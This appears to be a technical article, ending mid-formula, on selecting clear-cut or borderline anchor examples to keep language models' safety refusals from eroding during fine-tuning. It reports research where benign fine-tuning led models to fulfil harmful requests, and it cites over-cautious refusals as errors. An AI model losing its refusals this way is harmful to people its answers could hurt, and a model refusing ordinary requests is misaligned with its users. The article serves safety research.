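# Clear-cut and borderline examples as anchors for preserving learned behaviour

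## What anchors are and what they are meant to preserve

Developers train a language model on general text, then on examples of good behaviour, and later they or their customers often train it again for a particular job. This last step, called fine-tuning, can weaken behaviour the model learned earlier. A common remedy is to mix a few examples of the old behaviour, called anchors, into the new training data. The number of anchors a developer can keep is usually small, so they have to choose between clear-cut examples, which the model handles with confidence, and borderline examples, where a small change in the model changes its response.

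Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, refuses when a user asks it how to rob a bank. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained the model for 200 steps on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. Afterwards it answered the same request with a plan for the robbery, although nothing in the Alpaca examples suggested that robbing banks is acceptable. The same amount of training on school maths problems left the refusal in place.

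A single request is weak evidence, so the researchers fine-tuned eight chat models on several kinds of harmless datasets, producing 138 new versions. In 84 of these, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils) rose by at least ten percentage points. Two other language models judged the answers, with no human check, and the largest model tested had 32 billion parameters. The exact rates should therefore be treated with some caution, but the damage is clearly common.

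### How further training erases old behaviour

A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training requires a loss, a number that grows as the model's output on an example gets further from the target answer. The gradient of the loss is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest. Each training step computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a model that already works.

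The trouble comes from which examples enter the calculation. Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021), in *Rehearsal revealed*, write the loss over a dataset $D$ as an average:

$$R(D, w) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in D} \mathcal{L}(f_w(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $w$ is the model's parameters, $f_w(x_i)$ is its output on input $x_i$, and $y_i$ is the target. In ordinary training, every example is equally likely to land in a batch, so the average step improves the model on the data as a whole. In fine-tuning, the old examples are never sampled. The average step then follows only the loss on the new data, and no term in that loss counters any damage to old answers, which is how forgetting happens. The Alpaca examples can make the model forget its refusal to help bank robbers without contradicting it, by shifting parameters the refusal depends on.

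Replay means training on anchors together with the new data, so that the old examples count towards the loss again. In the image-classification experiments of Verwimp and colleagues, each batch held ten new examples and ten stored ones. A step that ruins the response to a stored example raises the loss, and later steps correct it. Verwimp and colleagues picture the loss as a landscape over the parameters, with the old model in a valley where the old task's loss is low. Training with replay first moves towards where the new data alone would lead, then turns and follows the valley's edge.

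The weakness of this method is that a model can fit its few stored examples almost perfectly and still do worse on the rest of the old data. Verwimp and colleagues observed this overfitting in practice. An anchor set of twenty harmful requests is of little use if the model refuses those twenty but answers other harmful requests. A good anchor also preserves the model's behaviour on inputs outside the set.

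Besides anchors, Shanbhag, Moser and colleagues (2026) list two other kinds of remedy in *CARES*: constraining how far the parameters may move, and changing the network's architecture so that tasks interfere less. Adjusting the training settings can also help. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) changed only the batch size and the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and in one comparison this turned a large loss of earlier abilities into a slight gain. An experiment that compares anchors under badly chosen training settings may therefore be measuring how well they repair damage that better settings could have avoided.

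To understand the choice between anchors, suppose a single score determines whether a model refuses a request. The model refuses when the score is positive and answers when it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of inputs that score zero, and an input's margin is how far its score is from zero. If one request scores 6 and another 0.5, and fine-tuning lowers both scores by 1, the model still refuses the first but now answers the second. This is a simplification, since a model can also lecture the user or offer a safe alternative, but it is good enough to reason with.

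### Three things one might want to keep

"Preserving behaviour" can mean at least three different things, and they call for different anchors.

The most familiar aim is accuracy on old tasks. Shanbhag and colleagues use two standard measures. Final average accuracy is the mean over all tasks once training ends. Forgetting is the average, over earlier tasks, of the best accuracy the model ever reached on each task minus its final accuracy. Neither measure depends on which questions the model gets right, so a lost answer and a newly gained one cancel out. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) fine-tuned a model whose average accuracy on four other tasks barely changed, although it lost a number of correct answers and gained about as many new ones. This swap is harmless to someone who cares only about the average, but to detect it they also report retention,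 the share of initially correct answers that stay correct. Anchors for this aim need correct answers and good coverage, meaning they represent much of the variety in the old data.

Someone who has built a product on the old model may want the new one to keep its responses unchanged. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines a negative flip as an answer that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The rate of negative flips among initially correct answers is one minus retention. *MUSCLE* (2024) also considers cases where both models are wrong, but in different ways. It argues that if the new model cannot do better, it should at least stay consistent with what users expect. Taken to its limit, this aim makes the old model the standard, including its mistakes. The natural training target is then the old model's stored output on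 the anchor, either probabilities or raw scores, and no person needs to label anything.

Safety work usually has a third aim, which is to preserve the intended behaviour. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company's models should act, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as an attempt to make intended behaviour explicit. The *Model Spec* also states that OpenAI's production models do not yet fully reflect it, so a developer who copies such a model's outputs copies the shortfall too. Under this aim, the target has to come from the written rules or from people who apply them. One base model used in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) already fulfilled about half of a set of harmful requests, so matching its outputs preserved quite different behaviour from training on safe answers. Average scores are also a poor guide,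 because a better answer to a maths question does not make up for fulfilling a request to build a bomb.

Suppose a user asks how to poison a wasps' nest in the attic, and the old model wrongly refuses. If the aim is to preserve the old model's responses, the anchor's target should be the refusal. If the aim is to preserve intended behaviour, the target should be a helpful answer, though that anchor corrects the model rather than preserving anything. If the aim is to preserve accuracy, a test that includes the request counts the refusal as an error, so fine-tuning that happens to remove it is an improvement.

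On clear-cut requests the three aims mostly coincide, because the old model confidently does the right thing and everybody wants it to continue. The aims diverge near the boundary, where the old model makes more of its mistakes. Disputed examples, on which informed people disagree or the rules conflict, are harder still because there may be no intended answer to write down, even though the old model's output is easy to store. So a developer who includes borderline anchors has to decide what the anchors are for, which isn't necessary if they are all clear-cut.

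### The case for each kind of anchor

The argument for borderline anchors is that they help locate the boundary, since far fewer boundaries fit a handful of close cases than fit a handful of obvious ones on either side. Borderline inputs also have the least room for drift, so they should be the first to be classified differently. *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2026) argues that methods that rehearse points clustered around the centre of each class mostly reinforce easy regions and neglect the areas near the boundary. Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues (2025), in *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature*, report a similar view from research on choosing training data, where examples far from the boundary are often redundant.

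Choosing hard or borderline examples as anchors has problems. Moser and colleagues warn that rules that look for hard or influential examples also tend to pick up outliers, and a wrong label can make an easy example look hard. *Class-incremental learning* (2020), a survey of methods for adding new classes to a classifier, notes that choosing examples by their distance to the boundary assumes that the boundary will not shift too much, and fine-tuning may well shift it. Learned behaviour is also not always lost on borderline inputs first. Cao and colleagues used the original model's internal activity to score each harmful request, and the requests that the model later failed to refuse were not mainly the ones with borderline scores.

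Clear-cut anchors carry the features that most members of a class share, so each one plausibly protects many similar inputs at once. *Memory-efficient Continual Learning with Prototypical Exemplar Condensation* (2026) makes the same point about prototypes, single points that capture the central tendency of a class. A well-known selection rule in *Class-incremental learning* applies this principle by adding examples one at a time, choosing each to bring the average of the stored set as close as possible to the average of the whole class. Clear-cut examples also seldom have wrong labels. Hardly anyone would mislabel a request for help with a bank robbery, whereas two careful people might well disagree about a question on lock-picking. But clear-cut anchors may be redundant. Fifty blatant requests for bomb instructions may protect little more than five would, and none of them shows where the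 boundary lies between legitimate chemistry questions and harmful ones.

Since both arguments are reasonable, some methods store both kinds of example. *ProDER* (2025), a system for predicting faults in electricity grids, stores some examples close to the centre of each class to keep its core and some far from the centre to keep neighbouring classes apart. A setting controls the proportion. The method assumes that examples far from the centre are near the boundary, but an unusual example can sit far from the centre on the side where no other class lies. A harmful request in a rare language, for example, might be unusual in this way and still be clear-cut. Choosing examples for coverage is therefore different from choosing them by margin. It also involves a trade-off: Shanbhag and colleagues point out that pure coverage can favour isolated oddities, while a preference for dense regions collects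 near-duplicates.

### Learning a boundary and keeping one

Four research fields are relevant to choosing anchors. Active learning studies which unlabelled examples are most worth paying a person to label. Coreset selection looks for a small subset of a dataset that trains a model about as well as the whole. Influence functions estimate how a model's predictions would change if it were retrained without a given example (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, *Under the Influence*, 2026). Continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another, includes direct experiments on replay.

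Only the last of these deals with the problem that anchors are supposed to solve. Moser and colleagues define the ideal coreset $S^*$, within the budget, as

$$S^* = \arg\min_{S}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(x, y; \theta^{S})\right]$$

where $\theta^{S}$ is a model trained on $S$. In active learning the model trains on the newly chosen examples plus those that already have labels, but the test is the same: how good is the model that these examples produce? Influence functions also ask about learning, since they imagine a training run with one example missing. One of their main uses, according to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), is to trace a model's errors back to particular training examples, including mislabelled ones.

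For replay, Shanbhag and colleagues state a different ideal. In slightly simplified notation, the best memory $M^*$ is

$$M^* = \arg\min_{M}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}\left(\theta_{\text{new}}(M)\right)$$

where $\theta_{\text{new}}(M)$ is the existing model after further training on the new data with $M$ mixed in, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}$ is its loss on the old tasks. The model already knows the old material before $M$ does any work. An example that was redundant for learning, because a thousand others taught the same thing, may be just what is needed once the thousand others are gone. The reverse can happen too: an example that was very informative during learning may concern a part of the boundary that the new training never disturbs. Results from active learning and coreset selection are therefore suggestive about anchors, and no more than that.

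The formula also shows that the best anchors depend on what the model learns next. Llama needed help to keep refusing the bank robber after training on Alpaca, but not after training on the maths problems. Shanbhag and colleagues explain that practical continual-learning methods use proxies because the next task is usually unknown when the memory has to be chosen. A developer about to fine-tune a language model is often better placed because they already have the new data. The formula fits all three aims, with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}$ measuring errors on old tasks, distance from the old model's outputs, or departures from the intended behaviour, depending on the aim.

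Cao and colleagues found direct evidence that a model can lose a behaviour while keeping the distinction behind it. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model, then applied the same probes to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probes worked as well as before, even in models that now fulfilled most harmful requests. But at the last position before the answer begins, the internal activity for harmful requests had drifted towards the harmless side. A probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it, and the experiment leaves open whether the drift causes the weaker refusals. Still, these models seem to have recognised harmful requests without acting on that recognition. If so, anchors would have to protect the link between recognising harm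 and refusing, which is a smaller task than teaching a model what harm is.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found a similar split in a controlled setting. They trained small models on an artificial grammar with several interchangeable ways to express each symbol, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of these ways. The models soon stopped producing the missing forms, but could still predict what came next when those forms appeared in context. A model trained on two languages and fine-tuned on one behaved similarly. An artificial grammar is very different from refusal, but Luo and colleagues kept training for orders of magnitude longer and found that the internal representations eventually decayed as well, which the probes could not show. After fine-tuning that long, anchors would have to teach the old distinction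 again, and the advice from active learning and coreset selection might apply more directly.

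## How examples are scored as clear-cut or borderline

Comparing clear-cut anchors with borderline ones requires a way to tell them apart. Researchers have proposed many scores for this, mostly for image classifiers, but scores that sound alike can rank the same examples very differently. A finding that "hard" examples make good anchors therefore means little unless we know how the experimenters measured hardness.

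Most of the scores assume a classifier, which gives each class $k$ a number $\beta_k$, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities $p_k$ that add up to one. A classifier with two classes, "refuse" and "answer", is enough to follow most of what comes next.

### Scores from the model's output

The margin compares the correct class $y$ with its strongest rival. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, write it as

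$$m(x) = \beta_y - \max_{k \neq y} \beta_k$$

A large positive margin means the example is clear-cut, a margin near zero means it is borderline, and a negative margin means the model got it wrong. Computing the margin takes one forward pass, which means running the model once on the example without training it. In active learning, the examples don't have labels yet, so methods use the gap between the two highest probabilities instead. That gap can't be negative, so it doesn't distinguish a confident mistake from a confident correct answer.

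Predictive entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability:

$$H(x) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class gets all the probability and highest when all classes get the same, so a high value means the model is uncertain. Computing it also takes one forward pass. With two classes, entropy and the gap between the two highest probabilities always rank examples the same way. With three classes they may not. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have no gap, but their entropy (0.69) is lower than that of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 (1.09).

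### Scores from an example's neighbours

A model represents each input internally as a list of numbers, its embedding $f(x)$, and similar inputs tend to have embeddings close together. The distance to the class centre is

$$d(x) = \lVert f(x) - \mu_y \rVert$$

where $\mu_y$ is the average embedding of the class. A high value means the example is unusual for its class. The cost is one forward pass for every example in the class, plus some arithmetic. The score works poorly for a class made up of several clusters. Requests that a model should refuse include bomb-making and tax fraud, and the average of the two may resemble neither.

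Typicality avoids this problem by looking only at nearby examples. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, define it as the inverse of the average distance to the $K$ nearest neighbours, with $K = 20$:

$$\text{Typicality}(x) = \left( \frac{1}{K} \sum_{x_i \in K\text{-NN}(x)} \lVert x - x_i \rVert \right)^{-1}$$

An example has high typicality when many other examples have embeddings close to its own. Finding these neighbours takes extra computation, since a simple search compares every pair of examples. Typicality ignores labels, so a typical example can still be borderline. For instance, thousands of people might ask almost the same question about medicine doses, and that question might fall right where a model switches between answering and refusing.

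Both scores depend on the embedding. *Unsupervised Feature Learning with Emergent Data-Driven Prototypicality* (2023) points out that different training setups produce different embeddings, which lead to different conclusions about which examples are prototypical.

### Scores from the training history

Learning speed is the share of epochs (passes through the training data) after which the model classifies the example correctly. In Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, the formula is

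$$\text{speed}(x, y) = \frac{1}{E} \sum_{e=1}^{E} \mathbb{1}[f^e(x) = y]$$

where $f^e$ is the model after epoch $e$ and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is one for a correct answer and zero otherwise. If the model gets an example right from the tenth of 100 epochs onwards, its speed is 0.91. High values mean easy examples. The score costs almost nothing if someone records it during training, because the model makes these predictions anyway. Goldilocks, a replay method by the same researchers, uses it to leave out both the fastest and the slowest examples.

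A forgetting event, in the sense of Toneva and colleagues, is a change from a correct answer to a wrong one during ordinary training on a single dataset. The score counts these events:

$$F(x) = \sum_t \mathbb{1}[\text{acc}_t > \text{acc}_{t+1}]$$

where $\text{acc}_t$ is one if the model is right at check $t$. To save computation, they check an example only when it comes up in a training batch, so the count is a lower bound. A high count means that the boundary has crossed the example many times, and often that its label is wrong. When Toneva and colleagues changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the mislabelled examples were the ones the network forgot most.

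Learning speed and forgetting events can rank the same two examples in opposite orders. An example that the model learns at epoch 60 and gets right in every later epoch has a speed of 0.41 and no forgetting events. One that it gets right in every other epoch has a higher speed, 0.5, but about fifty forgetting events.

The error norm, or EL2N, comes from Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*. It is the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, averaged over training runs:

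$$\text{EL2N}(x, y) = \mathbb{E}\, \lVert p(x) - y \rVert_2$$

Here $y$ is a list with a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. With two classes, the error in a single run is $\sqrt{2}\,(1 - p_y)$, which is zero for a confident correct answer, 0.71 on the boundary and 1.41 for a confident mistake. The highest scores therefore go to examples the model confidently gets wrong, where mislabelled examples tend to collect, and borderline examples score in the middle. Paul and colleagues found that leaving out a small number of the highest-scoring examples improved the trained model.

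The gradient norm, or GraNd, is the average length of the loss gradient for a single example:

$$\text{GraNd}(x, y) = \mathbb{E}\, \lVert \nabla_w\, \ell(p(x), y) \rVert_2$$

Paul and colleagues justify this score by considering the effect of removing one example from a training step. Removing it changes how fast the loss on any other example falls by at most a constant times the removed example's gradient norm. An example with a low score therefore can't have much influence at that step. An example with a high score might, though its gradient could also cancel against others.

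GraNd takes more compute than EL2N. *Coresets from Trajectories* (2025) explains that EL2N comes straight from logged predictions, while GraNd needs another forward pass and a backward pass for every example in each epoch scored. Paul and colleagues averaged both scores over ten training runs. They first reported that GraNd also worked on an untrained network, but Kirsch, in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* (2023), could not reproduce this and traced the original result to a software bug. Paul and colleagues then corrected their paper.

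These four scores normally require the original training run, which someone who downloads a finished chat model doesn't have. They could still compute the two norms on the finished model, but large models fit their training data so well that most of the values would be close to zero. For language models, that mostly leaves scores based on outputs and neighbours.

### How far the scores agree

An early attempt to compare such measures was Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*. They deliberately did not define a prototypical example, and instead ranked images by five plausible measures:

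- how much one must alter the image before the model changes its answer
- how little the model's output changes after further training on held-out data
- how well an ensemble of different models agrees on the image
- how confident that ensemble is on average
- how much privacy protection, which adds noise to training and hides rare examples, the models can have and still classify the image correctly

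They had also tried the gradient norm, which varied too much from one trained model to another, and the order in which a model learns examples, which varied between architectures.

The second measure records how much an example's output drifts when training continues, which is close to the drift that anchors are meant to limit. On three of the four datasets it correlated very strongly with the first measure, so the images nearest the boundary were generally those whose outputs moved most. This supports the idea that borderline examples are the most fragile. However, the further training used more data of the same kind, whereas fine-tuning usually introduces a new kind. In addition, Cao and colleagues did not find that lost refusals were mainly borderline.

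The five measures mostly agreed, with some exceptions. Models were very confident about handwritten 1s, although a small alteration could turn them into another digit. 1s with serifs were far enough from the decision boundary and caused little disagreement in the ensemble, but models trained with strong privacy protection misclassified them because there were so few. Models were also confident about some odd images labelled "shirt" that looked like dresses, apparently because they had memorised them.

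Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, give more reason to treat the scores as interchangeable. They compared ten scores on CIFAR-10, including forgetting events, EL2N and GraNd, most of them averaged over 40 training runs. All the rank correlations were above 0.6, and a single underlying component accounted for about 85% of the variation. But individual rankings were noisy. When they split the data into easier and harder halves using five runs, then again using five others, 5% to 20% of the examples changed halves. This may matter less than it seems for anchors, because the developer wants to preserve one particular model and only that model's boundary counts.

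In *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning*, Du, Song and colleagues (2025) found that methods meant to find difficult examples can select easy ones, and can differ widely in what they select. They generated 600 points in two classes and applied a method that treats points far from the centre of their cluster as difficult. Most of the points it selected were easy by the usual standard, because the model classified them correctly and they lay far from the decision boundary. When the method used the model's losses instead of embeddings, it selected points near the boundary. On real language tasks, Du and colleagues also compared it with a method that looks for low confidence during training. Each method selected 30% of the data, and only about 30% of their selections overlapped, which is what chance would produce.

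These results are compatible because the main comparison by Kwok and colleagues includes no score based on distance in an embedding space. Most of its scores track the model's errors during training. Such scores agree fairly well with one another, but there is no reason to expect them to agree with distance from a centre, since an unusual example need not be close to another class. A replay experiment that stores "hard" examples chosen by this distance may therefore have tested unusual examples rather than borderline ones.

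### Three meanings of borderline

People call an example borderline when the model is uncertain about it, when it is unusual, or when people disagree about the right response. Margin and entropy measure the model's uncertainty, while typicality and distance to the class centre measure how unusual the example is. For disagreement, *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses the variance

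$$\sigma^2 = h(1 - h)$$

where $h$ is the probability that an annotator would label the example positive. It is zero when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when opinion is evenly split. It is also the most expensive of these measures, since several people have to label each example.

An example can have any one of these properties without the other two. If an over-cautious model refuses half the time when asked how to poison a wasps' nest, it is uncertain, but pest-control questions are common and hardly anyone would want a refusal. A request in Faroese for help robbing a bank is unusual, but the model may refuse it reliably and people will agree that it should. Questions about how to pick a front-door lock are fairly common, and a model may answer them confidently, but people disagree about whether it should.

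In practice the properties often occur together, which is probably why people merge them. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) recorded the probability a model gave to the correct label in each epoch. On a dataset of sentence pairs, annotators often disagreed about the examples with a low average probability. A low average can also indicate a mistake in the data. When they used the average to flag suspicious labels in a commonsense reasoning dataset and checked a sample by hand, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) finds that thirteen language models disagreed with one another much more on texts that divided human coders.

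Inferring agreement among people from a model's confidence is much less reliable than the reverse. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, tested four fairly small language models on content moderation and found that uncertainty rose with disagreement among annotators. But when a model chose a label that no annotator had chosen, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that annotators disagreed on 39% of the response pairs in one dataset and 24% in another. Yet on these pairs, reward models, which score responses for use in training, favoured one response about as strongly as when people agreed. A developer who picks clear-cut anchors by the model's confidence alone will probably include some disputed examples.

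### Scoring refusals in a language model

A chat model writes text instead of choosing from a list of classes, but a developer can ask it the same thing many times and count the refusals. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models, 20 times each, and another language model judged whether each response refused, partly complied or complied. Larsen's stability index is the share of responses in the most common category:

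$$\text{SSI}(x) = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of responses in category $c$ and $N = 20$. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one kind of response. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable, with an average index of 0.57, and those about self-harm were the most stable at 0.99, though Larsen sorted requests into these categories by keyword. Some of the instability comes from the judge: two judges gave the same verdict on only 89% of the responses they both saw. The 20 samples also mixed four temperatures, which control how random the model's choices are. To score anchors, it would be better to use the temperature at which the model will run.

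Twenty samples can't separate degrees of clear-cutness. A model that refuses a request 86% of the time still has about a 5% chance of refusing 20 times in a row. The gap in log-probability between two responses is finer:

$$g(x) = \log p(\text{refusal} \mid x) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid x)$$

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the pieces of words that the model produces one at a time. The gap $g$ is the log-probability of the refusal minus that of the other response. It corresponds to a classifier's margin, because the difference between two classes' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. If the model could give only these two responses, it would refuse with probability $1/(1 + e^{-g})$, which is 99.8% for a gap of 6 and 62% for a gap of 0.5.

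The developer writes out the two responses and runs the model on each to get its probability, which takes much less work than generating and judging 20 answers. But there are many ways to refuse, and longer responses get lower probabilities because they have more tokens. Comparing short openings of equal length helps, but it misclassifies cases where the model starts politely and refuses in its second sentence.

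Disagreement among annotators can be used without adaptation to score how borderline an example is, provided they were asked whether the model should refuse. Disagreement in preference data may reflect something else, since Zhang and colleagues found that annotators also disagree about which of two refusals is better.

The table shows invented scores for six requests on three measures. The ranks in brackets run from most to least borderline. For refusals and for people's opinions, a request is more borderline the closer the split is to even.

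| Request | Refusals in 20 samples | Average distance to 20 neighbours | People out of 10 who would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison a wasps' nest | 10 (1st) | 0.30 (4th) | 0 (joint 4th) |
| Print the full lyrics of a recent song | 13 (2nd) | 0.35 (3rd) | 4 (2nd) |
| Write a poem in which an alchemist brews poison | 16 (3rd) | 0.70 (2nd) | 2 (3rd) |
| Pick a front-door lock | 2 (4th) | 0.25 (5th) | 5 (1st) |
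| Rob a bank, in Faroese | 19 (5th) | 0.90 (1st) | 10 (joint 4th) |
| Rob a bank, in English | 20 (6th) | 0.20 (6th) | 10 (joint 4th) |

A developer who can keep only two borderline anchors would keep the wasps' nest and the lyrics if they went by refusals, the Faroese request and the poem if they went by distance, and the lock and the lyrics if they went by people's opinions. Five of the six requests are among the two most borderline on at least one measure, and only the English bank robbery is clear-cut on all three.

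Scores that need a correct label also have a problem with the lock request, because people split five to five on whether to answer or refuse it, so the score depends on who labelled it. The model refuses this request about 10% of the time. If the annotator's label is "answer", the error norm is 0.14 and the example looks easy. If the label is "refuse", the error norm is 1.27 and the example looks like one of the hardest in the set.

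## How one example holds a boundary in place

In a support vector machine, a kind of classifier from the 1990s, borderline examples alone fix the boundary. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, set out to separate two classes with the widest possible gap. They gave each input a score $w \cdot x + b$ and each training example a label $y_i$ of 1 or −1, and required that every example satisfy

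$$y_i (w \cdot x_i + b) \geq 1$$

Among the boundaries that meet this condition, the one with the shortest $w$ leaves the widest gap. Support vectors are the examples on the edge of the gap, where the left-hand side equals 1. The solution is a weighted sum of the support vectors, and every other example has a weight of zero.

Suppose harmful requests lie at 0.5, 2 and 3 on a single scale, and harmless ones at −0.5 and −2. The boundary is at 0, halfway between the two closest opposites, which are called support vectors. Deleting the request at 3, or moving it to 300, doesn't move the boundary. Deleting the one at 0.5 shifts it to 0.75. When the classes overlap, a "soft margin" version lets some examples fall inside the gap or on the wrong side, with a penalty, and these become support vectors too. On real problems, Cortes and Vapnik found that support vectors could make up as little as 3%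 of the training data.

They also used support vectors much like anchors. To save computation, they split the training data into portions and solved the problem for the first portion. They then kept only its support vectors and added any examples from the next portion that violated the condition. Later portions may turn the boundary so that a discarded example that was once safely outside the gap now falls inside it.

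Two later papers apply the idea to other classifiers. In *Lightweight Dataset Pruning via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty*, Cho, Shin and colleagues analyse a simple linear classifier and conclude that if only one point can be kept, it should be the one nearest the boundary. In *Mind the Boundary*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2024) look for the support vectors of deep image classifiers by counting how many small, deliberately harmful changes to an image it takes to change the model's answer. A new network trained on only the half of CIFAR-10 with the lowest counts lost no accuracy. They also prove that two classifiers' error rates can't differ by more than the share of inputs on which their answers differ, so a model whose anchors keep its boundary nearly fixed can't lose much accuracy.

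### The pull of a single anchor

Neural networks usually train with a smoother loss, and its simplest case is logistic regression. Let $x$ measure how harmful a request looks. The score is $f = wx + b$, and the probability of refusing is

$$p = \sigma(f) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f}}$$

The hard label $y$ is 1 if the model should refuse and 0 if it should answer. The loss is

$$L = -y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

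Differentiating the loss with respect to $p$ gives $(p-y)/(p(1-p))$. The sigmoid's own derivative is $dp/df = p(1-p)$. Multiplying the two cancels the $p(1-p)$ and leaves

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f} = p - y, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (p-y)\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = p - y$$

So an anchor pulls on the model in proportion to the model's error on it. A second differentiation gives the curvature weight:

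$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial f^2} = p(1-p)$$

The rate at which the pull changes with the score peaks at 0.25 on the boundary and falls towards zero far from it.

Let the old model have $w = 2$ and $b = 0$, so it refuses with probability $\sigma(2x)$ and its boundary is at $x = 0$. A request for help robbing a bank is at $x = 3$, and the model refuses it 99.8% of the time. A question about picking a neighbour's lock is at $x = 0.25$, and the model refuses it 62% of the time. The model should refuse both, so both have the label 1. Fine-tuning lowers $b$ to −1, which moves the boundary to $x = 0.5$, and the model now usually answers the question about the lock.

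The table shows how strongly each anchor pulls $b$ back up, which is $1 - p$, as the drift gets worse.

| $b$ after fine-tuning | Boundary | Pull of the anchor at 3 | Pull of the anchor at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.378 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.622 |
| −4 | 2 | 0.119 | 0.971 |
| −7 | 3.5 | 0.731 | 0.998 |

After mild drift, the borderline anchor pulls about 90 times as hard as the clear-cut one. The clear-cut anchor's pull doesn't reach 0.1 until $b$ has fallen to −3.8, and by then the model answers every harmful request below $x = 1.9$. Once $b$ reaches −7, the model has started helping bank robbers, and both anchors pull strongly.

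These pulls are on $b$ alone. The pull on the slope $w$ is the error times $x$, which gives the anchor at 3 an advantage once there is an error to correct. Suppose the model takes one training step on a single anchor with a learning rate of 1. After mild drift, the borderline anchor moves the boundary from 0.5 back to 0.18, while the clear-cut anchor moves it only to 0.49. After severe drift, the clear-cut anchor moves it from 3.5 back to 1.5, while the borderline anchor moves it only to 2.7. Borderline anchors therefore respond early, but they aren't necessarily better at repairing a badly damaged model.

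### The cost of a borderline anchor

The borderline anchor pulls on the boundary even before any drift. The old model refuses the question about the neighbour's lock 62% of the time, but the hard label sets the target at 100%, which produces a pull of 0.378. One training step at a learning rate of 1 moves the boundary from 0 to −0.18, and the model starts refusing some harmless requests. A second step moves it to −0.31. If a question about picking one's own front-door lock is at $x = -0.25$, the model now refuses that too. Using the old model's stored output as the target would remove this initial pull. The clear-cut anchor largely avoids this problem because its pull before drift is only 0.002.

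Adding the question about one's own lock as an anchor, with the label 0, keeps the boundary at zero. The old model refuses this question 38% of the time, so the anchor pulls $b$ down with a strength of 0.378, which exactly cancels the upward pull from the other request. Their pulls on the slope add up. Each request contributes $0.378 \times 0.25 = 0.094$, so together they push $w$ up with a strength of 0.189. The steeper slope moves the probabilities on either side of the boundary closer to 0 and 1. With hard labels, $w$ never quite stops growing, because no finite slope makes the probabilities exactly 0 and 1.

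During replay, the anchors and the new data both pull on the boundary, which settles where the pulls balance. The table shows where the boundary settles if the slope stays at 2 and the new data pull $b$ down with constant strength.

| Anchors | New data pull with 0.05 | New data pull with 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request at 3 | 1.53 | 2.58 |
| Harmful request at 0.25 | −1.22 | −0.17 |
| Harmful at 0.25 and harmless at −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

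The clear-cut anchor stops the boundary only after it has drifted a long way. The borderline anchor on its own overshoots, most of all when the new data do little damage. Only the pair keeps the boundary close to zero in both cases. A clear-cut pair at 3 and −3 would prevent the overshoot, but the boundary could still move almost freely between −1.5 and 1.5, because the combined pull of that pair stays below 0.05 throughout that range.

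The difference comes from the curvature weight, which is 0.235 for each member of the borderline pair and 0.002 for each member of the clear-cut pair. When $b$ starts to move, the borderline pair's restoring pull therefore grows about 95 times as fast as the clear-cut pair's. The borderline pair pulls $b$ back whichever way it moves, whereas a lone borderline anchor keeps pulling it in one direction.

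### What influence functions measure

The calculation so far covers one or two anchors, but in training, the effect of an example also depends on all the others. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate how the loss on a test example $z_t$ would change if a training example $z$ counted slightly more:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_t) = -\nabla L(z_t)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

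The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Multiplying the result by $-1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, estimates the effect of removing $z$ altogether. For logistic regression with labels of 0 and 1, the formula becomes

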